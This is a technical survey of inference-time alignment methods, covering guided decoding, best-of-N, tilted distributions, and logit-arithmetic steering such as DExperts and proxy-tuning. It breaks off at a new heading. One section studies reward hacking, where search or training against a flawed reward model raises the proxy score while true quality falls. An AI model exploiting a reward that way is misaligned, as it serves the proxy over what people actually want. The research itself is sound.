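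"FUDGE: Controlled Text Generation With Future Discriminators" compared FUDGE, applied to GPT2-Medium, with a fine-tuned version of the same model. A couplet counted as a success if the new line had the right metre, rhymed and ended a sentence. For topic control, the paper counted how many related words from a hidden list appeared in each text.

| Task | Original model | Fine-tuned | FUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
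| Successful couplets | 0% | 21% | 44% |
| Related words per text | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

The couplet result is partly due to how FUDGE divides the problem. It used three classifiers, for metre, rhyme and sentence endings, and added their log-probabilities. The training data, sampled from GPT2-Medium, contained almost no correct couplets, but each classifier could still learn its own part. The fine-tuned model had to learn all three at once from similar data. Fine-tuning might work much better for a developer with a large collection of real couplets.

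Control also lowered the couplets' automatic grammar score from 0.52 to 0.44, for both FUDGE and the fine-tuned model. FUDGE can't guarantee the desired behaviour, because the classifier makes mistakes and the program considers only the 200 most likely tokens at each step.

### Forecasting a reward

FUDGE works with yes-or-no attributes. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, extended the idea to any numerical reward. Their prefix scorer estimates V, the average reward the finished text would earn if the original model wrote the rest. At each step, the program draws token t with probability proportional to

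p(t) × exp(λ × V(text so far, t))

where λ sets the strength of the control. At λ = 0 this is ordinary sampling.

"Controlled Decoding from Language Models" trains the prefix scorer in two ways. One follows FUDGE: the model writes a complete text, and the scorer learns to predict that text's reward from each of its prefixes. The other, CD-Q, requires the value of an unfinished text to equal the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the model's probabilities. The value of a finished text is its reward. CD-Q can learn from texts that the model did not write, and when the reward was response length, its predictions were much less noisy than those of the FUDGE-style scorer.

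The same scorer can also guide generation in blocks:

1. The model writes K alternative continuations of M tokens each.
2. The prefix scorer rates the text with each continuation added.
3. The program keeps the highest-rated continuation and discards the others.
4. It repeats this until the text ends.

Blockwise control generates about as many tokens as best-of-N with N = K, but it selects after each block instead of once at the end. It can also show the user each block as soon as that block is selected.

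### The link with reinforcement learning

A program that pursued the reward alone would always return the top-scoring text, however strange. Both controlled decoding and reinforcement learning therefore usually include a penalty for moving away from the original model. The standard measure of that movement is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which Özgü and colleagues used to test repairs to masking. For a new distribution q and the original distribution p, it is

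KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y))

where the sum runs over all complete answers y. The divergence grows as q favours answers that p considers unlikely.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty looks for the q that maximises

average reward under q − β × KL(q‖p)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is the same ideal end point that the Lancaster group relied on when it fine-tuned models to match the power distribution:

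π(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the tilted distribution. To see why it is the best choice, one can write the objective as a single sum and substitute π, which turns it into

β × log Z − β × KL(q‖π)

The first term doesn't depend on q. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if q equals π, so the objective is highest at q = π. Guided decoding could in principle sample from exactly this distribution without changing any weights.

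For example, suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt:

| | Reward | Original model | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Answer B | 1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Answer C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Average reward | | 0.35 | 0.81 | 1.38 |
| KL from the original | | 0 | 0.25 | 1.11 |

At β = 1, the weights are 0.70 for A, 0.25 × e = 0.68 for B and 0.05 × e² = 0.37 for C, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities in the table. Halving β weakens the penalty and makes C the most likely answer. Always returning C would earn a reward of 2, but its KL divergence would be log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. At β = 1, the objective would be −1.0, compared with 0.56 for the tilted distribution.

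If the original model gave a fourth answer a probability of zero, no reward could raise it, because zero times anything is zero. Real models never give exactly zero, but for a one-in-a-billion answer to become as likely as one that started near certainty, its reward must be higher by about 20.7 × β. The ideal result of penalised reinforcement learning is the same distribution, so the same limit applies to it.

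Several earlier methods are special cases. Power sampling is the case where the reward is the model's own log-probability. If the reward is the log-probability that a text has attribute a, then β = 1 gives the distribution FUDGE approximates. A reward of zero for valid texts and minus infinity for invalid ones correctly conditions the model on validity, which masking does not.

### Why practice departs from the ideal

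To sample from the tilted distribution one token at a time, a program needs the right kind of forecast. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, give it as the soft value

v = log(average of exp(r(y)/β) over the ways the model might finish the text)

and the weight of a token is p(t) × exp(v). Mudgal and colleagues' V averages the reward itself, which gives a different answer when outcomes vary. Suppose two tokens are equally likely. The first always leads to a reward of 1, while the second leads to 0 or 2 with equal chance. Both have an average reward of 1, so V leaves them at 50% each. At β = 1, the soft values are 1 and 1.43, and exact sampling picks the second token 61% of the time. Mudgal and colleagues point out that their method solves a token-by-token version of the problem, which is more restrictive than the version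 for whole answers.

Forecasts are also inaccurate. On pairs of answers that people had ranked, Mudgal and colleagues' reward model picked the preferred one 71% of the time, while their prefix scorers managed about 63% even on complete answers. Madhow and colleagues prove that the probability of any outcome differs from its ideal value by at most

½ × e^(2B) × √(sum of the average squared forecast errors at each step)

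where B is the largest possible size of the reward divided by β. For rewards between −1 and 1, the factor in front is 3.7 at β = 1 but about 11,000 at β = 0.2. This is only an upper limit, but it suggests that strong steering needs very accurate forecasts. Practical programs cut corners as well. The method in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), for instance, scores only the few tokens that the model ranks highest.

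Without a forecast, a program can use rejection sampling, accepting each whole answer with a probability that depends on its reward. This is exact, but Huang and colleagues note that it can take around exp(R/β) samples, where R is the range of the reward. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 22,000 samples for one answer. Madhow and colleagues reduce the computation by accepting or rejecting at each step and learning how strict to be. On a diffusion language model, which fills in a text over several passes instead of writing from left to right, their method matched the rewards of best-of-N with 20% to 40% fewer calls to the model when the prompt was fixed.

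Reinforcement learning falls short of the tilted distribution for other reasons. Training takes a finite number of imperfect steps, and developers often stop it early or leave out the KL penalty. Without the penalty, the tilted distribution is no longer the target. The same weights must also work for every prompt, including prompts unlike those in training, whereas the tilted distribution is defined separately for each prompt and best-of-N approximates it anew each time. A learned prefix scorer falls between the two, because it must generalise from its own training prompts.

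### What best-of-N does to the distribution

Best-of-N needs no forecast, because it scores only finished answers. It also has no β, but N plays a similar part. The KL divergence between its output and the original model is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N

| N | 4 | 16 | 100 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest KL divergence | 0.64 | 1.84 | 3.62 | 5.91 | 10.0 |

Doubling N eventually adds only about 0.69, so even very large samples keep the output fairly close to the original model.

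In the example with three answers, best-of-4 returns C if at least one of the four samples is C, which has probability 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. It returns B 57% of the time and A 24%. The average reward is 0.95 and the KL divergence from the model is 0.46. A tilted distribution with the same divergence (β ≈ 0.76) would have an average reward of 0.99, so best-of-4 achieves most of the reward possible at that divergence.

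*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) studies when best-of-N and penalised reinforcement learning coincide. For a single draw, they are identical only if the rewards follow one particular exponential-shaped distribution. For long texts, they become nearly the same per token if the reward is a sum over neighbouring tokens and the number of samples, N, grows exponentially with length. At a budget of 0.1 units of KL per token, a text of 200 tokens would require about 485 million samples. The result explains why the two methods behave so similarly, but needing this many samples makes it impractical for generating long answers.

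Blockwise control is a way around this problem. Its KL limit is the best-of-K limit multiplied by the number of blocks. With K = 6 the limit is 0.96 per block, so three blocks allow about as much movement as best-of-50, whose limit is 2.93. In Mudgal and colleagues' experiment on response length, blockwise control with K = 6 matched best-of-50.

### When search exploits a flawed reward

These methods assume that the reward measures what people want. A learned reward model only approximates this, and a more extensive search is more likely to find answers that the model scores too highly. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

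Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying for huge numbers of human ratings. They let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people, used its preferences to train smaller reward models, and optimised GPT-3 models against those. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the gain in gold score followed

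d × (a − b × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b depend on the reward model. They chose this formula from results up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the best N were 100, the gain would not disappear until around five million samples. Best-of-N therefore tends to degrade slowly with a reasonable reward model, but a poor one can do damage much sooner. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a quarter of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which human raters disagree, and best-of-N got worse beyond 16 samples.

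Huang and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a bound. For rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constant factors, the answer falls short of a good one by at most

C × log(1/ε) / N + √(N × ε²)

where C again measures poor coverage and ε is the scorer's typical error. More samples shrink the first term, because a good answer is more likely to be among them, and enlarge the second, because so is a bad answer with an inflated score. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the total is about 0.56 at N = 100, 0.31 at N = 440 and 1.0 at N = 10,000. They also prove that on some problems no choice of N lets best-of-N do as well as the best possible method.

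Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the picture. In their mathematical model, the largest achievable gain grows in proportion to

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds roughly log M, more search cannot help, because the data contain no further information about which answers are better. For best-of-N, this means that the useful number of samples grows at most in proportion to the number of comparisons.

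They tested how the gain depends on M, the number of training preferences, using a reward model of 70 billion parameters as the gold standard. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its preferences. The best gain over all N up to 8,192 closely followed √(log M), as did the best gain from a tilted distribution over the same samples. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest reward model, though, log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the strongly diminishing returns.

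Fine-tuning has the same problem. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning also raised the gold score and then lowered it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for methods such as DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. With best-of-N, though, a developer who notices the decline can simply lower N.

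### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy is to stop searching sooner, but the best N differs between prompts and is usually unknown. Huang and colleagues propose a more cautious way of weighting answers. Instead of multiplying each probability by exp(r/β), their method multiplies it by

(r − c)/β, or zero if that is negative

with c set so that the probabilities add up to one. This weight grows in a straight line and not exponentially, so a single rare answer with an enormous score cannot take over. In the example with three answers, β = 0.5 gives A 21%, B 57.5% and C 21.5%, with an average reward of about 1.0. An exponential tilt with the same average reward gives C 30%. If C's high score is a mistake, the cautious method suffers less from it.

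They prove that this method's worst case is within a constant factor of the best possible and that its guarantee doesn't weaken as N grows. They also compare it with best-of-N at N = 8,192 on Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the model's ordinary answers.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, cautious | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, cautious |
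|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

The cautious method clearly helped with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-N gave worse answers than no selection. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error, and the cautious method used its best β for each task, which gave it an advantage. Using a better reward model made more difference than using a better selection rule.

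Another remedy keeps best-of-N but changes what it maximises. In one version that Ichihara and colleagues study, the program picks the answer with the highest

r(y) + β × log p(y)

so an answer needs a higher score if the model considers it improbable. They show that a version that samples from the corresponding tilted distribution is equivalent to preparing for the worst case, in which an adversary may lower the rewards within certain limits. A simpler variant, which uses a term for sentence length instead, did as well or better in their experiments. That suggests that length was one of the main things their reward models got wrong.

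A single score can't represent some preferences, such as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, treat choosing an answer as a game between two players who each propose answers, and look for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. In the circular example, that means picking each answer a third of the time. Their two methods clearly outperformed the original model on three datasets and approached the performance of fine-tuned models.

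### Decoding against reward-based fine-tuning

Mudgal and colleagues made the broadest direct comparison. They used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, to compare controlled decoding and best-of-N with three training methods: PPO, DPO and IPO (a variant of DPO). A larger model judged the results in the dialogue and summarisation tasks.

| Task | Token by token | By block | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
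| Longer responses | Beat all three training methods | Better still | On par with control by block |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | Little improvement | Well ahead of PPO and IPO | Best |
| Summaries | Not tested | Ahead of IPO | Best |

The decoding methods did better in these rankings, which compare results at the same KL divergence from the original model. That comparison favours best-of-N, which raises the score with little divergence. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model for the same gain, and they warn against using KL to compare different methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-N, so training could still give the better final result.

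The comparison also ignores the compute used for each answer, since a fine-tuned model needs only one sample. Mudgal and colleagues therefore drew the same number of samples from the DPO model and kept the best one. With 4, 8 or 16 samples, blockwise control still produced a better trade-off on response length. But a length reward is easy to predict from an unfinished text and has no hidden flaws to exploit, so this test is close to the ideal case for controlled decoding.

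On dialogue, combining DPO with blockwise control worked best. Blockwise control needed only 8 alternatives per block on the DPO model to match the results it got with 32 on the original model, because DPO had already made good continuations more common. But with four samples, plain best-of-N on the DPO model did as well as blockwise control.

The prefix scorer also worked with larger PaLM 2 models that were not used in its training, and performed on par with best-of-N. A developer who replaces the main model may therefore not need to retrain the scorer.

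Later tests of token-by-token control have been less encouraging. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) found that it produced no meaningful improvement for Llama3-8B-Instruct on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, where Mudgal and colleagues' token-level method had also struggled. Changing the reward model, the strength of control, the amount of training data or the design of the scorer did not help, although a similar scorer had worked with Qwen-3-8B. Methods that judge longer stretches of text do better, probably because helpfulness is hard to predict from half an answer.

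The method in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) inserts a few tokens to steer the model towards better continuations, rather than only choosing among answers the model has already written. It picks these tokens using the reward model's gradients, which indicate how a change to the text would change the score. The model then continues from words it might never have generated itself.

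## Borrowing from a second, tuned model

A small language model can steer a much larger one without being trained as a scorer. Developers fine-tune the small model, then subtract its original next-token scores from its new ones. The difference shows how tuning changed the model's preference for each token in the vocabulary. Developers can add this difference to the larger model's scores without changing that model's weights.

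### The logit-difference formula

The shared formula works on the models' raw token scores, or logits:

new logits = large model's logits + α × (small tuned model's logits − small untuned model's logits)

where α sets the strength. Adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities, so the chance of a token t is proportional to

p_large(t) × (p_tuned(t) / p_untuned(t))^α

The logarithm of the ratio acts as a reward that the small model learned during tuning, so this is a form of the tilted distribution.

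Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models Using Small Language Models*, illustrate the idea with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The answer is Paris, and the year was 1955. With invented numbers and α = 1, the calculation could look like this:

| Next token | Large, untuned | Small, untuned | Small, tuned | Tuned / untuned | Large × ratio | Result |
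|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.675 | 75% |
| Beijing | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.25 | 0.113 | 13% |
| 1955 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.108 | 12% |

The large model usually gives a year, though it favours the right city over the wrong one. The small tuned model usually gives a city but is no more likely to give the right one. Together they give "Paris" a probability of 75%, higher than any of the three models does alone. At α = 2 this rises to 85%, and "1955" falls to 1%. "Paris" stays six times as likely as "Beijing" at any α, because only the large model favours one over the other.

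Tuning would not necessarily have changed the large model in the same way as the small one. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) applies the formula to models that should forecast from past information but whose training data includes what happened next. According to the paper, the formula can recover the desired model exactly only if the true difference is linear in the logits.

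### DExperts

In *DEXPERTS*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) used the formula to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They tuned an "expert" on about 1.4 million online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and an "anti-expert" on about 160,000 that at least half the annotators had marked as toxic. The program added the expert's logits and subtracted the anti-expert's, with α = 2. It chose only from tokens in GPT-2's own top-p set, so the experts could not introduce a token to which GPT-2 gave a very low probability.

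An automatic toxicity classifier scored 25 short continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, and lower values suggest more fluent writing.

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| Expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
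| GPT-2 with the anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| DExperts with smaller experts | 11.8% | 38.2 |

The expert had little effect on its own, so most of the effect came from the contrast with toxic text. The further training used no toxic examples, so it is a weak stand-in for fine-tuning in general. Human raters also saw a smaller improvement than the classifier measured. They judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic.

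Steering was harder when GPT-2 strongly tended to produce the opposite tone. On prompts that GPT-2 never continued in a positive tone, a version of DExperts trained on film reviews produced positive text 36% of the time.

### Emulated fine-tuning and proxy-tuning

Two papers from 2024 subtract an ordinary untuned model instead of an anti-expert, and try to imitate fine-tuning as a whole. Mitchell and colleagues called this emulated fine-tuning and used it to study what models learn at each stage of training. They combined a large untuned model with the tuning of a small one, and a small untuned model with the tuning of a large one. They used GPT-4 to judge how helpful the answers were and to count factual errors.

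Applying the effect of a small model's tuning to a large untuned model achieved 67% of the gain in factual accuracy from the small chat model to the large one, but only 30% of the gain in helpfulness. Applying the effect of a large model's tuning to a small untuned model achieved 31% of the gain in factual accuracy and 73% of the gain in helpfulness. This suggests that factual knowledge depends more on model size during pretraining, and helpfulness more on model size during fine-tuning.

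In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used the same formula with α = 1 to steer Llama 2 models of 13 and 70 billion parameters with a pair of 7-billion-parameter models. They report that, averaged over five measures, proxy-tuning closed 91% of the gap between the untuned 13B model and its chat version, and 88% for the 70B model. These figures look far better than those for emulated fine-tuning, but they measure the gap from the large untuned model, which is very bad at following instructions. The last two columns below show the results for the 70B model from both starting points.

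| Test | Untuned 70B | 7B chat | Proxy-tuned 70B | 70B chat | Gap closed from untuned 70B | Gap closed from 7B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% | 70% |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% | 27% |
| GSM8K | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% | 31% |

The last column is the fairer test, because anyone who can run proxy-tuning already has the 7B chat model. It also isolates what the large model adds, because if the untuned 7B model replaced the 70B model in the formula, the two untuned terms would cancel and leave exactly the 7B chat model.

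Proxy-tuning sometimes beat direct tuning. When the 70B models answered misleading questions in their own words, 92.3% of the proxy-tuned model's answers were true, compared with 85.8% of the directly tuned chat model's. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that changing the weights can damage knowledge that proxy-tuning preserves.

The transfer worked worst for code. When the tuned model was a 7B model specialised in Python, the combined system did worse than that model alone in three of four tests. In the fourth, the proxy-tuned 70B model solved 70.7% of a set of Python exercises within ten attempts, compared with 68.9% for the 7B specialist and 89.2% for a directly tuned 70B model. The paper's tentative explanation is that a larger model's general training adds little once the small model has specialised.

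Mitchell and colleagues had more success on HumanEval with a general chat model. They multiplied the difference between the large and small untuned models by 1.5, and the combination solved 25.6% of the problems. The 7B chat model solved 12.8% and the 70B one solved 28.0%, so the combination closed 84% of the gap between them. But the untuned 70B model solved 20.7% by itself, which was already enough to close over half of that gap.

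### Varying the strength of alignment

The formula can also adjust an already tuned model. Developers using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty have to choose the penalty's strength, β, and trying several values normally means training several models. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) avoids this repeated training by using only one aligned model and the reference model it started from, usually a model fine-tuned by imitation.

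The tilted distribution gives each answer a factor of exp(r/β), and changing the penalty to β/λ raises that factor to the power λ. The ratio of the aligned model's probability to the reference model's gives the factor up to a constant, so the new distribution is proportional to

p_reference(y) × (p_aligned(y) / p_reference(y))^λ

for each whole answer y. At λ = 0 this is the reference model, at λ = 1 the aligned model, and above 1 it imitates training with a weaker penalty. In practice, the program mixes the logits at each token:

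new logits = λ × aligned logits + (1 − λ) × reference logits

Like lowering the temperature, this is only approximate, because the program rescales probabilities at each token rather than over whole answers. Suppose the reference model writes "a" half the time and "b" half the time, and follows "b" with "c" or "d" equally often. Let the factors exp(r/β) be 2 for "a", 3 for "bc" and 1 for "bd".

| Answer | Reference | Aligned, λ = 1 | Exact, λ = 2 | Token by token, λ = 2 |
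|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 50% | 44% | 50% |
| bc | 25% | 37.5% | 50% | 45% |
| bd | 25% | 12.5% | 6% | 5% |

The two "b" answers have an average factor of 2, the same as "a", so alignment leaves the first token at 50–50 and the program has no change to amplify there. But λ = 2 squares the factors, giving 4 for "a" and 9 and 1 for the two "b" answers. The "b" average is now 5, so exact sampling picks "b" more often than "a".

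The approximation worked well in tests. On summaries of Reddit posts, the mixed models performed much like models retrained at each penalty, even at λ above 1, and their results correctly showed that the original penalty was too strong. Very high values of λ degraded the text. When asked how to make a fake credit card, one 7B chat model gave instructions at λ = 0, refused at λ = 1, and refused in garbled English at λ = 10.

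Running two full-size models doubles the time and memory for each answer. Liu, Guo and colleagues therefore suggest using the method to find a good penalty and then retraining once. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead fine-tunes a single model to reproduce the mixture.

### Training the small model inside the combination

In proxy-tuning, developers tune the small model alone and hope that the change suits the large one. Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*, train it while it is already attached. Their combined model draws each token with probability proportional to

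p_large(t) × p_adapter(t)

with no untuned model to subtract. Reinforcement learning scores the texts that the combination writes, but it updates only the adapter. Running GPT-3 throughout training would have cost too much, so they trained the adapter with a stand-in, a GPT-2 model that imitated GPT-3's outputs, and then attached it to GPT-3.

One task was a harder version of CommonGen in which the keywords had to appear in a set order. GPT-3 succeeded 37.0% of the time, a fine-tuned GPT-3 72.9%, and GPT-3 with the adapter 88.5%, ahead of GPT-4 at 84.8%. Fine-tuning GPT-3 cost $156.82 and the adapter method $28.59, but the lower figure covers only the GPT-3 outputs for the stand-in, not the computation to train the two smaller models. The fine-tuned model was trained to imitate human sentences, while the adapter was rewarded for using the keywords in order, which is what the test measured.

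The toxicity test is a better comparison because it includes versions of GPT-2 that earlier work had tuned directly with reinforcement learning. GPT-2 produced a toxic continuation for 4.4% of prompts when tuned with PPO and 3.5% when tuned with another algorithm, Quark. With adapters trained by the same two algorithms, the shares were 2.9% and 3.1%. The share for DExperts was 12.8%, so direct tuning did much better than DExperts and about as well as the adapters. Each adapter in this test was a GPT-2 Large, as big as the model it steered. On GPT-3, an adapter about a thousandth of GPT-3's size also worked well.

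*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) likewise includes the large model's logits when training the small one. It warns that if these logits are given too much weight, the small model relies on the large one and learns less from the examples.

### Transferring long reasoning

These early results come from GPT-2, GPT-3 and Llama 2, and mostly involve style, format or short answers. In 2025, researchers tried to transfer the long reasoning that models learn from reinforcement learning or from a stronger model's worked solutions.

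Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to steer Qwen2.5-32B. On the AIME 2024 problems, the large model scored 14.6%, the small one 16.2%, and the two together 22.5%. Over six benchmarks, the method closed 45% of the gap between the large model and a 32B model fine-tuned on 1,000 worked examples, and 30% of the gap to one fine-tuned on 800,000. The combined model went back to check and correct its work, which the large model rarely did alone. It also sometimes reported contradictions that did not exist, or failed to recover from a wrong assumption.

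*RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) transferred the effect of reinforcement learning from smaller Qwen2.5 models to the 32B model. The table shows the average accuracy of single answers, except for the untuned model, which used greedy decoding.

| System | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned 32B | 68.6% | 3.3% |
| Tuned 7B alone | 76.3% | 15.6% |
| 32B steered by the 7B pair | 79.0% | 16.4% |
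| Tuned 14B alone | 78.2% | 14.4% |
| 32B steered by the 14B pair | 80.7% | 18.3% |
| 32B tuned directly | 81.3% | 27.6% |

Relative to the untuned 32B model, the 14B pair recovered 95% of direct training's gain on MATH500 and 62% on AIME. Relative to the tuned 14B model, it recovered 81% and 30%. The transfer was weakest on the harder problems, and a 1.5B pair helped even less. A large size difference between the pair and the model it guides may also weaken the transfer, since the 7B pair recovered more of the MATH500 gain for a 14B model than for the 32B model.

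A tuned model can improve a larger model that already performs much better. Zhang and colleagues took the change that reinforcement learning had made to a 1.5B reasoning model and added it to a 32B reasoning model. The 32B model's AIME scores rose from 45.8% to 47.5% for 2024 and from 35.0% to 37.9% for 2025. The small model alone scored 30.0% and 23.8%, so copying its answers could not explain the gains. But the gains are small. With 30 problems and eight attempts at each, the 2024 gain amounts to four more correct answers out of 240.

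### Personal preferences from a prompt

The small model doesn't always need tuning. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gets the difference in logits by giving one small model two prompts, such as "You are an AI assistant" and "You are an emotional AI assistant". That difference represents the attribute "emotional". *Drift* then adds a weighted sum of several such differences to the large model's logits.

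To find a user's weights, the program needs 50 to 100 pairs of answers, with the user's preferred answer marked in each. It measures how much more each attribute prompt favours the preferred answers than the rejected ones, and gives larger weights to attributes with larger differences. Weights can be negative. Kim and colleagues started with about 40 attributes and used seven for generation. For one person who used chatbots to learn a language, the program found a strong preference for concise answers and a dislike of old-fashioned ones.

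With 100 examples per user, the personalised answers beat the large model's ordinary answers 61% to 63% of the time, compared with 51% to 53% for a model trained with DPO on the same examples. The users in this test were personas that GPT-4 played, and the judges were GPT-4 and a reward model trained on its choices. For real people, Kim and colleagues measured only how well the method predicted preferences, though they also showed a few sample answers. They expect that ordinary training may do better once a user has provided a lot of data.

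### Access and cost

All these methods need the large model's logits, or at least the probabilities of its most likely tokens, so they can't be used with a service that returns only text. DExperts worked on a version of GPT-3 whose provider revealed the probabilities of the top 100 tokens. For GPT-3.5, Liu, Han and colleagues could see only the top five and could not ask the model to continue a partial answer, so they could test only multiple-choice questions.

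The models must also share a vocabulary, since the program adds scores token by token. Zhang and colleagues avoided this requirement by matching each token to the most similar string in the other vocabulary, and their Qwen guide improved models from three other families. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) instead combines predictions for single bytes, which all text has in common. With this method, two OLMo 2 models of one billion parameters each, one tuned and one untuned, improved Llama-3.1-8B, which then also outperformed the small tuned model.

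The program usually has to run one large model and two small ones for every token. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, this reduced the speed from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second. Mitchell and colleagues made their 70B combination about 2.5 times as fast by having the small tuned model draft several tokens, which the other two then checked in one pass.

### What the large model contributes

These methods count as decoding-time methods because the large model's weights never change, but most of them depend on training another model. That training can supply behaviour the large model would almost never produce on its own. Liu, Han and colleagues tuned a 7B model on solutions that put the final answer after four hash signs. More than 99.7% of the proxy-tuned models' answers then used this format, although only the small model had been tuned on it.

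The small model can also supply facts. In the GPT-3.5 test, the questions were about news from after GPT-3.5's training data ended, and the small model had trained on articles retrieved for those questions. Using the small model raised accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%. A better search through GPT-3.5's own probabilities could not have added that news.

When the combination beats both the large untuned model and the small tuned one, the large model must be contributing something that the small one lacks. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, it contributes the choice of city. But the better result does not show that the large model could have produced the same answers without the small model's guidance.

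Ouyang and colleagues argue that an untuned model already has most of the ability needed for reasoning. They gave the untuned 32B model the solutions of its directly tuned counterpart, one token at a time, and the untuned model's top choice for the next token matched 95.2% of the time. This supports the view that tuning changes few choices, but at each step the untuned model had been given the tuned model's correct working up to that point. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, it would still have chosen differently at about 48 points, and a single wrong choice can be enough to make the answer wrong.

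## What training adds that decoding has not matched

The case for decoding depends on the model already giving the wanted output a usable amount of probability. A better decoder might do the same job as reinforcement learning if the training only makes such outputs more common, but a decoder that works with the old weights cannot select outputs that the model can produce only after training.

Researchers disagree about which of these happens, partly because they study different effects of training. Training can amplify complete solutions that the model already writes occasionally, teach it to combine skills it has only used separately, or supply knowledge it lacks.

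### Giving the base model more attempts

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning only amplifies abilities the base model already has comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, by Yue, Chen and colleagues. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on checkable mathematics problems. The trained models did better with one sample per problem, but as the number of samples grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 samples per problem. Results were similar for programming problems and for mathematics problems with images.

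A model can improve and still fall behind at large k. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and training makes the model much better at the first but worse at the second.

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average, 1 sample | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. After training, more problems had success rates near 100% and fewer had rates of 10% or 20%, but more also had rates of zero. In one training run, single-answer accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

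Reduced variety explains part of the decline. When the trained model was sampled at a temperature high enough to make its output as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

These results leave a lot of room for better decoding. Yue and colleagues trained one model with six reinforcement learning algorithms, and each trained model's single-answer accuracy was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. A decoder that could pick out a correct answer whenever the base model's 256 samples contained one would therefore beat all six.

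### Lucky guesses and average probabilities

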